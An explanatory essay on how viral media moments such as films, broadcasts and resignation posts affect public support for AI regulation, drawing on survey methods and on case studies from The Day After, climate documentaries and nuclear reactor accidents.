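# How viral media moments shift public support for AI regulation

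## How a viral moment is said to change opinion, and how to tell whether it did

Pollsters and academics have asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2014, and clear majorities in the United States now say they want government to regulate it. Journalists and campaigners often attribute changes in these answers to a viral media moment, which is a single item (a film, a video, a post, a news image), or the coverage of one event, that reaches a mass audience within days. The term also covers broadcasts from before the internet. In September 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic in a post that drew more than 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

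Most people already supported AI regulation, so it is not obvious what a viral moment could change. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys mainly from the United States and Britain and found general support for regulation, but low to middling trust in companies and governments to do it well. In December 2025, nine months before Coxon's post, 60% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, according to the trend in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A viral moment might increase that share. It might instead make the issue more important to existing supporters, make them hold their view more strongly, or only persuade politicians that the public cares.

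### Support, salience, intensity and perceived opinion

Support is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour a policy. Salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues, and pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem or pick priorities from a list. Navigator Research asked about both. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the share of Americans wanting more AI regulation rose from 60% to 66%, while the share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled from 7% to 21%, passing 11% in August and 16% in September. Someone who has favoured regulation for years but never considered it when voting can start to rank it among her priorities without changing her mind about the policy.

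Salience is also relative, so AI can climb a top-five list either because people worry more about AI or because they worry less about another issue. AI's figure had tripled from a low base, but in October it was still only level with crime and taxes, and far behind inflation (61%), jobs (44%) and healthcare (41%).

Intensity is how strongly people hold a view. Suppose 60% of respondents favour regulation, 20% "strongly" and 40% "somewhat", and a month later 35% favour it strongly and 25% somewhat. Total support is still 60%, so a headline that adds the two answers together would show no change. But the shift matters politically, because people with strong views are more likely to write to a legislator or vote on the issue.

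A viral moment can also change what politicians believe about public opinion without changing public opinion itself. Political scientists call this belief the national mood, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines as the way elected officials perceive the public's preferences. A legislator who sees a post with 100 million views and a full inbox may conclude that voters have changed their minds when they have not. If she had wrongly assumed that few voters cared, she may even end up better informed. Detecting this change would require surveying legislators, because polls of the public cannot measure it.

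A shift is temporary if opinion returns to about its old level within weeks or months. It is lasting if it still shows up when pollsters ask the same question a year or more after the moment. By that standard, it is too early to call a change that began in September 2026 lasting, however large it looks.

### Four accounts of how attention works

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on environmental concern by the American economist Anthony Downs, gives the oldest of the standard accounts. Downs thought that public interest in most domestic problems goes through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the pre-problem stage, some experts may be alarmed but the public pays little attention, even though conditions are usually worse than when it does take notice. In the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic series of events (Downs had in mind the American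 riots of 1965 to 1967) makes people suddenly aware of the problem and sure that society can solve it fairly soon. In the third, people gradually realise how much money a solution would take and what large groups would have to give up, including some who benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then, the public is usually discovering a newer issue. In the post-problem stage, the issue lingers with occasional revivals of interest.

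Downs thought that some effects of public attention outlast it. While attention is high, governments may create agencies and programmes, and these nearly always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the American government set up for the War on Poverty and which was still operating in 1972, after poverty had faded as a central issue. We can call this lock-in, meaning that a law or institution persists after the public concern that produced it has faded. Downs also held that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention on average than those the public has yet to discover.

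Downs held that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these share three traits: most people suffer from them much less than some minority does, they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not intrinsically exciting, or no longer are. AI clearly has the second trait at least partly, since many people use it and like it. It is less clear that AI has the third, because a technology that keeps producing new spectacles may hold attention longer than urban poverty or smog did.

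The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what triggers attention to a problem. A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time. Birkland's 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, adds that such events are relatively rare, that they may reveal possible future harms as well as present ones, and that the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. He called them "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance whether an event will have much effect, and many disasters have little. Unlike Downs, he argued that an event can bring about policy change that alters institutions and attitudes for the long term. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly capture attention but seldom produce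 a law, because rival advocates promote competing accounts of the problem.

Many viral moments don't fit Birkland's definition well. A filmed crash is a harmful event, but a film about a nuclear war or a resignation letter about a future danger has harmed nobody, and experts have usually discussed the danger for years. DeLeo and colleagues argued that even COVID-19, despite its deaths, didn't meet the definition, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. Evidence from floods and oil spills, which people experienced directly, may therefore not apply to events they only watched.

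John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* introduced the term "focusing event", asked why governments act when they do. He described three largely separate streams: problems competing for attention, policies that specialists have worked out as solutions, and politics, which includes the party balance, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. Most windows close unused. Attention moves on faster than anyone can draft a statute, so the proposal generally has to exist before the event. The same shock may therefore lead to a law in a country with a bill waiting and to none in its neighbour, even though opinion moved equally in both. On this account, the lasting effect is whatever passed while the window was open. A single event is rarely enough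 to open one, and DeLeo and colleagues point to research in which windows opened after experience with a problem had built up over several events.

The most psychological account is the availability cascade, which *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) defines as a self-reinforcing process in which publicly expressing a belief makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to express it. The process rests on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The cascade grows because people who know little about a risk reasonably take their cue from what others seem to believe, and because people with private doubts keep quiet or join in to avoid disapproval.

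Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with an imaginary resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that became a national scandal in the late 1970s over buried chemical waste. When the story breaks, she thinks the press is overreacting, and finds neighbours and editorials that agree with her. Each week she finds fewer of them. She begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious, and speaking up becomes more awkward. Eventually she starts voicing alarm too, which leaves the remaining doubters more isolated.

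A cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein worried mostly about scares over minor risks, but they also held that the activists who start cascades often do good by overcoming apathy about neglected problems, and that the same process can work in reverse, leading people to ignore a serious danger. How far a warning spreads is therefore no evidence of whether it is true. Kuran and Sunstein also saw no reason a cascade's effect must fade. Once doubters fall silent, others stop hearing the doubts, and a mistaken belief may last indefinitely. This is compatible with Downs's account of fading attention, because people can stop thinking about a danger and still believe in it. A pollster who tracked only salience would conclude that the moment had worn off, even if the beliefs it produced had lasted.

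### What kinds of evidence there are

Most of the evidence comes from repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time. These show net change but not who changed. If support rises by six points, 6% of the public may have become supporters while nobody stopped being one, or 20% may have become supporters while 14% stopped. A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, can distinguish these cases and show whether the new supporters later changed back. But taking part in a panel affects the participants. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, note that if participants tend to repeat their earlier answers, an event will look less influential than it was.

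Both kinds are scarce for AI. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes most surveys as snapshots from a single date. Two of the few recurring series come from the polling firm YouGov, which updates them twice a year. A series updated that rarely can miss a temporary shift, such as a jump in February that fades by June.

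Experiments test cause directly. Researchers randomly assign some people to watch a clip or read a message and others to see something unrelated, then compare their answers. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance beforehand. But the setting is artificial. In ordinary life people choose what to watch, hear the other side and talk it over with friends, and an effect measured minutes after a clip may fade within weeks. An experiment on isolated individuals also cannot reproduce a cascade, in which people respond to what they see others doing.

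When an event happens during a survey, researchers can compare the people who answered just before it with those who answered just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, tried this method on French satisfaction with the government around the Charlie Hebdo attacks of January 2015. The comparison is sound only if nothing else that affects the answers differs between the two periods, and if the date of a person's interview is unrelated to her opinions. Both conditions can easily fail. Interviewers often finish one region before starting the next, and people who are hard to reach answer late. The 2016 terrorist attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day, so the national holiday might explain part of any change in French opinion. The timing may also be deliberate. Muñoz and colleagues give the example of a partisan newspaper that times the release of a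 scandal, and someone who writes a viral post can time it in the same way.

The preprint *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* measures how often the method misleads, using more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. Each test looked for an effect where there was no event to cause one. A sound test should find a false effect 5% of the time. The standard methods did so more than twice as often, mainly because the mix of respondents changed during fieldwork and because opinions were drifting anyway. Even a correct result covers only the days or weeks around the event and doesn't show whether the shift lasted.

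### Why views are not people persuaded

A view count records how often a platform displayed an item. One person may account for several views, many viewers live in other countries, and some scroll past. Lichtenberg first cites 100 million views of Coxon's post, then refers to "over 100 million accounts", which is a much larger claim. View counts can be used to compare how widely posts circulated, but not how many minds they changed. A similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in May 2024, and one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic drew about 1 million in February 2026.

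A widely read post can persuade many people and still barely change national opinion. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 30 million American adults actually read a post calling for regulation. If 60% of them already favoured regulation, 12 million were left to persuade, and if the post persuaded one in ten of these, it gained 1.2 million supporters. That is less than half a percentage point of the adult population, too small for an ordinary poll to detect. A six-point rise would require a net gain of about 16 million supporters, which is more than all the readers who didn't already favour regulation. A change that large would have to come mostly through news coverage and conversation, or from some other cause.

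### Wording and the habit of agreeing

Polls that ask about AI "regulation" in general tend to find large majorities in favor, though the size of the majority depends a good deal on the question. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed in October 2026 said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. When Navigator Research asked that same month whether people wanted more regulation or less, 66% said more and 12% said less. In a Harris survey for Harvard, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).

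Part of the explanation is agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to say yes to whatever statement the interviewer reads out. It is strongest among people who have no settled view, and many people have none on AI regulation. They tend to say yes when asked only whether government should regulate AI, but offering "more", "less" and "about the same" gives them other answers to choose from. Respondents can also favour regulation without weighing its drawbacks, since few pollsters mention that a rule might delay a medicine or raise a price. And people who favour "regulation" may have quite different rules in mind, from labels on fake videos to a halt in development.

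Much of this inflation cancels out in the difference between two polls with the same wording, but comparing different polls can mislead. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September 2026 that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% for an AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September. The 14-point gap may not reflect any change in opinion within weeks of Coxon's post, because one poll surveyed voters and the other surveyed all adults, and they asked different questions.

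### A rise from 60% to 66%

Take the simplest favourable case. A pollster asks 1,000 people whether they want more regulation of AI, and 60% say yes. A viral moment follows. The pollster puts the same question to a new sample of 1,000, and 66% say yes. Both figures are subject to the luck of the draw, and the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by luck alone, combines the two:

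√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0215, or about 2.15 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about 4.2 points. The estimated rise is therefore 6 points, with a range of roughly 2 to 10. That range excludes zero, so the rise is statistically significant.

Real polls are less precise than this, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population. The design effect is the factor by which this weighting multiplies the variance. A design effect of 1.5 multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.5, to about 5.2 points, so the six-point rise is only just significant. The design effect can also be larger than 1.5. The AP-NORC poll that Labow reported had 2,140 respondents and a margin of 2.9 points, where simple random sampling would have given 2.1, which implies a design effect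 of about 1.9. That would make the margin on the six-point rise 5.8 points. Margins are much larger for subgroups. With 300 independents in each poll, even simple random sampling gives a margin of 7.7 points, so a six-point rise among independents could easily be noise.

Suppose, though, that the rise is real. It still does not show that the moment caused it. Bertoli and colleagues work out what a comparison of two polls actually measures. Leaving sampling luck aside:

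observed change = effect of the event + differences in who answered + other changes over time + anticipation + differences in misreporting.

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the last four terms. If people alarmed by the news are more willing to take a survey about AI, the second sample will lean towards regulation even if nobody has changed their mind. Other events between the polls can also shift opinion. Navigator Research's rise from 60% to 66% spans ten months. According to Lichtenberg, in that time opposition to data centres became a majority view and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support ways of pacing development. Anticipation matters where people knew that something was coming, as with a heavily advertised broadcast, and had begun to shift before the first poll. Misreporting matters where the event changes what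 people are willing to admit, which is the reputational half of a cascade. Some of the new 66% may be telling the interviewer what now seems respectable.

A researcher can narrow these possibilities but not eliminate them. Polls taken several times before the moment show whether support was already rising. Asking the same samples about an unrelated policy, such as farm subsidies, gives a hint of whether the mix of respondents has changed, since alarm about AI should not affect those answers. Distinguishing a lasting shift from a temporary one requires another poll a year later with the same wording.

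## The Day After and later disaster films

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to Overpeck's *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (2012), a history of the film's reception. ABC had announced the date well in advance, so several teams of researchers could question people before the broadcast, which is rarely possible with a viral moment.

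### What each side expected

*The Day After* follows families, doctors and airmen around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after the missiles land, and shows little of the politics that led to the war. Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive who thought of it, called it apolitical. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars to call President Ronald Reagan a liar. Officials in Reagan's administration had been telling Americans that they could survive a nuclear war, and one had recommended digging a ditch and covering it with doors and dirt. The Defense Department offered to help with the production only if the script made clear that the Soviet Union had started the war. David Craig, who wrote a book on the film, says in GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) that the filmmakers refused.

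The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals, began preparing for the broadcast in late summer. Its groups obtained advance copies, planned viewing parties and wrote discussion guides and a manual for members whom local stations might interview. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility alone appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the day it aired. One campaigner boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

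Conservatives also expected the film to move opinion, and objected for that reason. The preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime for supporters of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. William Rusher, publisher of the magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film would leave many people feeling hopeless and did not address how to prevent a nuclear war.

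Once the film aired, the administration changed its approach. Secretary of State George Shultz agreed in a live programme straight afterwards that nuclear war was unacceptable. He said that American policy had rested on this view for decades and that the administration wanted to reduce the number of weapons. Two days later Reagan called the film "well-handled" and said that its horrors were the reason for his policies. Viewers who kept watching therefore heard the government use the film to argue for what it was already doing.

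Neither side had much room to move opinion on the freeze. By 1982, as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, found that the public's expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was falling when the film appeared.

### What moved and what did not

William Adams and colleagues ran a national telephone survey on the evening of the broadcast, interviewing 510 people before the film and 418 after it. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reported no change in support for a mutual freeze, in opposition to unilateral disarmament, or in opinion on how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. Controlling for age, education, sex and party did not change these results.

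The psychologist Susan Fiske put support for a mutual freeze at 77% in this period. At that level of support, and assuming simple random samples of the size used in this survey, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.4 points. The results therefore make a ten-point jump very unlikely, but the survey could easily have missed a rise of two or three points. The results are also compatible with Craig's view, in the interview with GBH, that the film caused a "nominal" shift in a public that already favoured disarmament.

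One answer did move, in Reagan's favour. Adams asked whether Reagan or his Democratic rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. The share who refused to name either man rose from 47% before the film to 58% afterwards. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the journal version of the study, called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people draw closer to their leader when they feel threatened. Shultz's appearance is another possible cause, because it followed the film so closely that some of the later respondents may have seen it.

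Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) reported that nuclear war was more on people's minds after the broadcast, that they rated their chances of surviving one lower, and that fewer wanted to survive it. People also felt less able to help prevent a war through political action, yet were more likely to say they intended to join antinuclear activities. The increase in intended activism was strongest among viewers, but many of the other changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the controversy around the film had contributed to its impact.

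The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, in a 1985 article in the *Journal of Politics*, also found effects beyond the broadcast itself. People thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with others. They became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and the chances of rebuilding the country. Less educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry more about nuclear war. But the study found no change in policy preferences. Fiske (1986) reviewed these results with those of many other teams in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*.

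The same was true of every study of policy preferences in Fiske's review. She cited 14 papers, which covered arms control and defence spending as well as the freeze. Their samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and the interviews took place from minutes to months after the broadcast. Because many of the samples were small or local, the consistency across studies matters more than any single result.

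The studies agree less on other questions. Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in how likely people thought a nuclear war was and in how much they felt they could do about it. Adams found no change in how likely people thought war was, and Fiske concluded that neither belief had changed. Differences in study design may explain part of the disagreement. A panel can detect smaller changes because it compares the same person's answers before and after the film. Adams's "before" interviews took place only hours ahead of the film, after weeks of publicity that may already have shifted people's views.

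Most of the measured effects were short-lived. Fiske reported that the extra attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks and that the emotional impact lasted at least a couple of weeks. Six months after the broadcast, according to Overpeck, one high school student told the *New York Times* that the nuclear issue would weigh heavily in her first vote and that the film had something to do with it. Another said that he and his friends had talked about the film for a few days and then tired of it.

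Few viewers did anything that politicians would notice. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Overpeck writes that the White House switchboard needed a day to tally its calls, but Fiske, relying on Schofield and Pavelchak's work, reports no flood of calls or letters to the White House or Congress. Some people contacted antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

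### Two climate films

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a Hollywood disaster film in which global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age. According to the grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding, the researcher Anthony Leiserowitz designed three national surveys for before, during and after the film's run to test whether seeing a catastrophe on screen would change how Americans saw the risk. He found that people who had seen the film were more worried about climate change than people who had not. The State of SIE, a report on entertainment with social aims, also includes this comparison.

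Such a comparison cannot establish that the film caused the worry. People who already care about the climate may be more willing to spend money and an evening on a film about it, a problem known as self-selection. Researchers can adjust for age or party, but prior interest in the subject is harder to adjust for.

Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge reduced the problem of self-selection by questioning some cinemagoers before the film and others after it, so everyone in both groups had chosen to see it. Those who had seen it wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases but understood the science less well, according to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004). The film apparently made people more willing to pay while misinforming them. But the money was imaginary and viewers answered within minutes of the film ending, so the results don't show whether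 they would have spent real money or whether the effect lasted.

Researchers also looked at behaviour after *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), the documentary built around former vice-president Al Gore's lecture on global warming. The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark* describes a 2010 study in which Jessica Nolan surveyed moviegoers and students. Watching the film increased their knowledge of the causes of warming and their willingness to cut emissions, but a follow-up a month later found little change in their behaviour.

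*The Al Gore effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) examined purchases of carbon offsets rather than survey answers. Offsets are voluntary payments towards projects meant to cancel out the buyer's emissions. Jacobsen compared postal districts within ten miles of a cinema showing *An Inconvenient Truth* with districts further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases in the nearby districts rose by 50% relative to the others. The two groups had similar purchasing patterns at other times, so it is unlikely that the difference arose because the film played in greener places. But Jacobsen found little evidence that the new buyers bought again a year later. The purchases also don't measure support for policy, since a person can buy an offset and still oppose a carbon tax.

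### Did the audience already agree?

Self-selection can exaggerate a film's apparent effect when researchers compare viewers with non-viewers, as with *The Day After Tomorrow*, because people who already agree with a film are more likely to watch it. It can also reduce the film's real effect, because such an audience contains few people to convert. Campaigners who find that a film changed few minds often give this second explanation.

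Viewer self-selection explains little in the case of *The Day After*. People who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch, according to the dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, but more than half of American adults saw the film, including many opponents of the nuclear freeze. Gene Levy, a supporter of deterrence interviewed by the *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour*, dismissed it as propaganda to stop Americans from defending themselves. The Bartons, a couple who supported the freeze, called it a slap in the face for the complacent. Levy and the Bartons all thought the film opposed deterrence, and none of them changed their opinion after seeing it.

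High existing support is a better explanation, but it is also incomplete. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a series about a Soviet occupation of the United States, which liberals feared would inflame the public. Adams surveyed viewers before and after the series, and the think tank EPPC (1987) published the figures. The share who thought the country spent too little on its military stayed at 15%, while the share who thought it spent too much fell from 45% to 42%. Opinion barely changed, even though 85% of viewers did not initially think military spending was too low and so could have been persuaded.

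### A film without a proposal

Another reason, according to Fiske, is that *The Day After* did not address policy or whether political action could work. Someone horrified by the film could conclude that both sides should freeze their arsenals, or that America needed a stronger deterrent. Shultz and Reagan publicly drew the second conclusion. Fiske also cited research showing that thinking more about an issue tends to strengthen a person's existing response. The film could therefore have strengthened feelings on both sides without changing total support for a freeze.

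The freeze campaign had a proposal but could not present it alongside the film. ABC refused to run one group's advertisement during the broadcast or for 48 hours afterwards. People at viewing parties would have heard the case for a freeze, but most people watching at home would have had to seek it out.

Jacobsen's result fits this explanation, since buying an offset is a specific and fairly cheap action, and some people near the cinemas took it. *Lights, camera... action?* (Howell, 2011), a study of the climate film *The Age of Stupid*, also stressed that people need to believe they can do something about a problem and that it is worth doing. But none of these researchers showed one audience a film with a policy proposal and another the same film without it, so the explanation remains untested. A closer test would be a film shown where people could act on it politically, such as *Gasland*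 in towns that were considering fracking bans.

### Leaders and activists

Defenders of such films reply that surveys of viewers leave out the people who matter most. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed", and Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) credits the events of autumn 1983, including the film, with a stark reversal in his rhetoric and policy. If that is right, the film's effect on Reagan may have mattered more than its effect on the other 100 million viewers.

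The film's part in this is hard to isolate. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles, and in November Soviet commanders nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of an attack. There is no way to know what Reagan would have done if he hadn't seen the film. By Military History Now's own account, he already privately wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so the film may have strengthened an existing belief, as it seems to have done with ordinary viewers. Overpeck saw no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan ordered faster research on a missile shield and still insisted on placing new American missiles in Europe, and arms talks did not resume for more than a year.

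Reagan watched the film at Camp David in October, weeks before the broadcast, so its direct effect on him did not depend on a mass audience. The huge audience could have influenced him separately, by changing what he thought voters wanted.

The evidence for an effect on activists is somewhat better. New groups formed around the film, and more than 500 people attended a vigil in Lawrence. Overpeck concluded that the film drew many Americans into the debate even though it barely changed opinion on the freeze. Fiske thought that the few people who are always concerned about an issue have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because they create events that the media cover. But the movement had brought hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets of New York in June 1982, well before the film, and Crossen and colleagues found that the broadcast did not mobilise a new antinuclear crusade.

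Campaigners on AI have taken *The Day After* as a precedent, and the backers of the 2026 film *The AI Doc* hoped for a similar effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites Schofield and Pavelchak for the claim that *The Day After* raised the salience of nuclear war and mobilised the public, and adds that it affected opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. Schofield and Pavelchak did find greater salience, at least for some weeks, and stronger intentions to act. But the claim about opinion conflicts with nearly every survey on arms policy, and the claim about policy depends largely on whether one believes the film influenced Reagan. The paper also argues that nuclear war was unusually easy to imagine in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. A film about AI takeover could not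 draw on comparable memories, so it might struggle to raise attention even temporarily, as *The Day After* did.

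## Reactor accidents and support for nuclear power

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller in which an American nuclear plant nearly melts down and its owners cover up the danger, opened on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, but residents left the area and the accident drew enormous press coverage. Unlike *The Day After*, the film nearly coincided with a real accident. Pollsters had already been asking Americans about nuclear power for years, and they continued after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, so their surveys track opinion over decades rather than weeks.

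### Three Mile Island

Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls from the ten months after the accident. In one of the two main series, the polling firm Harris asked whether people favoured building more nuclear plants. Supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August but disappeared for a time in the autumn, when a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny published its report on the accident. By January 1980 it was back to 12 points.

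The lead of support over opposition exaggerates changes in opinion, because each person who switches sides is subtracted from one group and added to the other. The initial 25-point fall in the lead required only about 12 or 13% of the public to switch from support to opposition. In January the lead was still 14 points below its level before the fall, which corresponds to about 7% of the public. A little under half of the initial shift had therefore reversed after nine months.

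Answers to other poll questions hardly changed. In October 1978, 64% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were very safe or somewhat safe, and 67% did in the week after the Three Mile Island accident. Americans had already turned against having a plant in their own community, opposing it by 56% to 35% in the October poll. CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated that question shortly after the accident and got almost the same result. Gallup links a sharp rise in local opposition between 1976 and 1986 to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but that comparison also includes any change between 1976 and 1978, before either accident.

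The October 1978 polls also preceded *The China Syndrome*, so comparing them with polls from April 1979 cannot separate the film's effect from the accident's.

Support for restricting reactors depended heavily on the question. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered. Yet only 21% to 26% objected to more licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. These answers are compatible if many people wanted nuclear power with stricter rules. Only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently and build no more.

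### Mazur's hypothesis about the quantity of coverage

The sociologist Allan Mazur proposed in the early 1980s that more coverage of a technology increases opposition to it, even when the coverage is balanced or reassuring, and that opposition falls again when coverage declines. For example, an article might quote an engineer who says a reactor is safe and a critic who says it isn't. A reader who skims it may forget both arguments and remember only that reactors might be dangerous. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted Mazur as writing that opposition "rises and falls with the volume of reporting".

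The hypothesis can hold even if journalists are unbiased and accurate. According to Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*, a student page that summarises Mazur's work, reporting on Three Mile Island was generally accurate, and most factual errors came from government and business sources. Mazur thought the accident became such a big story partly because of *The China Syndrome* and partly because reporters could easily reach the area.

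The Harris series offers some evidence for this. Supporters lost their lead again in October and November 1979. There had been no new accident, but the Kemeny report had put the old one back in the news. But the report also criticised the plant's owner and the federal regulator, so readers may have responded to its findings rather than to the number of articles about it.

Mazur's own evidence was indirect. Gutteling points out in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* that Mazur judged public reaction by signs such as the size of demonstrations rather than by asking people what they thought. Demonstrations attract reporters, so coverage and opposition may each have increased the other. A few thousand committed protesters can also hold a large demonstration while national opinion stays the same.

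### Chernobyl and the years after it

The long American record fits the hypothesis less well. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who published a review of three decades of polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, later wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that a large majority supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, that the public was ambivalent after it, and that Chernobyl turned this into firm opposition. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants, 26% were in favour and 14% were undecided. Coverage of Chernobyl had faded long before then, so opposition should have faded too if it depended mainly on the current volume of news.

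The shift lasted, but it is less clear how much of it the accidents caused. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* argues that support for building more plants did not drop until three years after Three Mile Island. The accident coincided with the Iranian revolution and an energy crisis, when people could see a need for new plants. By 1982 energy was off the public agenda and people no longer saw that need. Bisconti also reports that confidence in plant safety increased after Chernobyl. Its polling has links to the nuclear industry, which gives it reason to play down accidents, but the partial recovery in the Harris series supports its point about timing.

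The end of American reactor orders is also consistent with a turning point before Three Mile Island. Rosa, writing in 2001, noted that nobody had ordered a reactor in the United States since 1978, the year before the accident. The journalist Henry Fairlie, quoted in the *Los Angeles Times*, wrote that American nuclear power had been "almost paralyzed" since the accident, and the newspaper attributed this largely to scare coverage. Coverage of the accident may have helped to keep orders at zero, but it cannot explain why they first stopped.

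### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Researchers in several countries were already running surveys that let them compare the same people's answers before and after the accident.

Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same 463 people by post in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the Fukushima accident, and in October 2011. Average acceptance of nuclear power fell moderately. Answers from the three surveys correlated strongly, so people who were more favourable than other respondents in 2010 mostly remained so. How people judged the accident depended heavily on what they had thought of nuclear power beforehand.

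The panel surveyed the same people each time, so the fall was not caused by changes in who was asked. It is less useful for measuring how long the accident's own effect lasted, because the Swiss government decided in May 2011 to withdraw from nuclear power, and by October respondents had heard months of debate about that decision.

Some individual changes did last. In *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power* (2014), Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller studied people in a separate Swiss panel who had gone from supporting nuclear power to opposing it or being undecided. The telephone interviews took place about 15 months before the accident and 20 months after it. With almost three years between interviews, though, some of these people would probably have changed their minds without Fukushima.

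The German evidence comes from the Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year and was in the field when the accident happened. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2015) compared Germany with Switzerland and Britain in *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics*. Environmental concern rose significantly among Germans, by about 20% according to the working paper *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*, probably because people saw a higher risk of a similar meltdown at a German reactor. More Germans also described themselves as very risk averse. But environmental concern is different from opposition to nuclear power, so the 20% figure does not show how many people stopped supporting reactors.

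Overall life satisfaction did not fall significantly in any of the three countries. *Natural Disaster, Policy Action, and Mental Well-Being*, an earlier version of the work, reported that mental distress rose by the equivalent of €250 per distressed citizen over three months, and that Germany's change of energy policy then offset the rise. The later versions found no significant effect on well-being, so the finding about distress is less certain than the one about environmental concern.

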